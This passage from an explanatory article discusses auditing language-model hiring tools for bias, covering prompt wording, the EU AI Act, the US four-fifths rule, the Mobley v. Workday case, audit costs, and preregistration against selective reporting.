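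The rules don't set a minimum ratio or require evidence that the score measures anything relevant to the job. Our hospital could publish a ratio of 1.0 or 0.79 depending on which question it asked, and readers wouldn't know which one it had used.

The rules also require the auditor to use historical data from real use of the tool where there is enough of it, which helps ensure that the audit covers the deployed question. But if the hospital switched from asking about quality to asking about hiring probability in March, a year of data would mix answers to both questions, and a single ratio would not properly describe the results of either.

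The EU AI Act classes systems that evaluate job candidates as high-risk, as Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) note in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*. The supplier must document the system's general logic, what it is designed to optimise, and how the supplier tested it. The tests must use measures and thresholds that were chosen beforehand and suit the system's purpose. The supplier must also tell employers the system's purpose and accuracy.

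These documents are a natural place to describe the target. A supplier that sells a "hiring probability" would presumably need to check, for example, whether about 70% of candidates with a score of 70% are hired. But the Act doesn't specifically require the wording of a prompt, and the technical documents are for the authorities, not for applicants.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for hiring systems. An employer therefore has to check the Act's current text to know whether the duties apply.

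Four US federal agencies issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. Under the guidelines, agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. They make an exception for differences that are based on small numbers and aren't statistically significant. This exception might well apply to the 0.79 in the example.

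An employer whose procedure has an adverse impact generally has to change it or validate it. To validate it, the employer can show that scores predict job performance, that the procedure samples the work, or that it measures a trait that is important for the job. The validation report should describe the procedure completely or include a copy. For a language model, that would presumably mean including the prompt.

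These standards suit a quality score better than a hiring probability. A hospital can't validate a score just by showing that it predicts who gets hired, because being hired isn't part of a nurse's work. A penalty for living far away would be hard to defend as a measure of nursing skill. The hospital might still defend it by showing that nurses with long commutes soon leave, since the Guidelines accept length of service as an outcome.

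Federal enforcement has weakened, however. An executive order of April 2025 directed the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the Justice Department to stop relying on disparate impact, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Under this legal theory, a rule that an employer applies to everyone can still be unlawful if it disadvantages one group without good reason. The EEOC has also deleted its guidance on assessing AI tools for adverse impact. Employers should check whether the agencies have since changed the 1978 Guidelines too. But an executive order can't repeal a statute, and applicants can still sue.

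### The Workday case

In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants are bringing disparate-impact claims against Workday, a software supplier. Workday argued that federal age-discrimination law doesn't let applicants bring such claims, and HR Dive reports that it cited two appeals courts that had agreed. The judge disagreed. In a ruling reported on 6 July 2026, she also refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* case page. On 22 June, she had allowed claims under California law to continue.

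On 10 November, Workday asked the judge not to let the applicants sue as classes, which it said could include millions of people. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the company also asked her to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim. Both requests were pending in mid-November, and no court has decided whether the software discriminated.

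Workday's argument depends partly on what its tools do. The applicants challenge three features: one compares a résumé with a job posting, another measures how well an application matches a vacancy, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says that two companies built them using different data, and that each employer decides whether to turn them on and how to configure them. It also describes itself as a vendor that made none of the disputed decisions.

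If the features measure different things, evidence about one may not apply to another. The descriptions suggest that two of the features measure fit, but they don't show whether either score also reflects a candidate's willingness to take the job.

The applicants can't rely on Workday's own tests to settle that, because the company doesn't have to hand over its bias-testing data. The judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects it, Law360 reported on 1 June.

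### Cost and selective reporting

Testing many wordings costs more than testing one, though model fees may be the smaller part of the expense. Anzenberg and colleagues estimated that scoring 1,000 pairs of résumés and jobs cost $0.80 with Llama 4 Maverick, $10.50 with GPT-4o and $21 with Claude 3.5. At those 2025 prices, the 15,360 requests in the proposed test of nurses would cost roughly $12, $161 and $323. People would also have to write the wordings, check that the paraphrases keep their meaning and interpret the results.

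The International Network considers it an open question which steps evaluators with little money should prioritize. A small hospital could start with the question it already uses, several paraphrases of it, and one question meant to measure something else.

Selective reporting is a more serious worry, because every extra wording gives an auditor another result to choose from. Suppose a tool's true impact ratio is so close to 0.8 that each wording has an even chance of passing. If the results are independent, an auditor who tries four wordings and reports only the best will report a pass 15 times out of 16 (1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.94). Results from the same applicants would be related, so the real figure would be lower, but still higher than with one wording.

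Wording is only one of the choices that allow this. Yashwant and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, calculated nine fairness measures for ten versions of a set of résumés, which gave 90 results. Even the neutral version, with no signs of age, sex or disability added, produced a borderline finding. Their report format corrects for multiple tests and shows each result against both a strict research threshold and a looser one for executives and lawyers. Printing both is a sensible precaution, because someone who quoted only the looser verdict could make the tool look better. Their system ranks candidates by the similarity between résumés and job descriptions, so it has no hiring question to reword. Auditors of a language model would also have to choose the wording.

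The auditor can remove most of this freedom by writing down every question and paraphrase, the main comparison, the treatment of ties and the threshold before running the test, and then publishing all the results. The International Network calls this kind of preregistration best practice, and in its version evaluators also draft the report before they start testing. A results table with an empty row for every wording would make a missing result easy to spot.

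The hospital should also use separate applications to choose its prompt and to run the audit. If it tries 20 prompts and keeps the one with the smallest racial gap, that gap is probably small partly by luck. The network suggests using roughly 70–80% of the test items to develop a prompt and the rest for the final results.

An auditor who fixes the wordings beforehand can still run private trials first, or choose paraphrases so similar that their results are bound to agree. An outside reviewer could reduce both risks by adding a few wordings that neither the auditor nor the software company has seen. Nobody outside a company can count the tests it keeps confidential, but a public register of planned audits would at least show which of those audits never reported a result.
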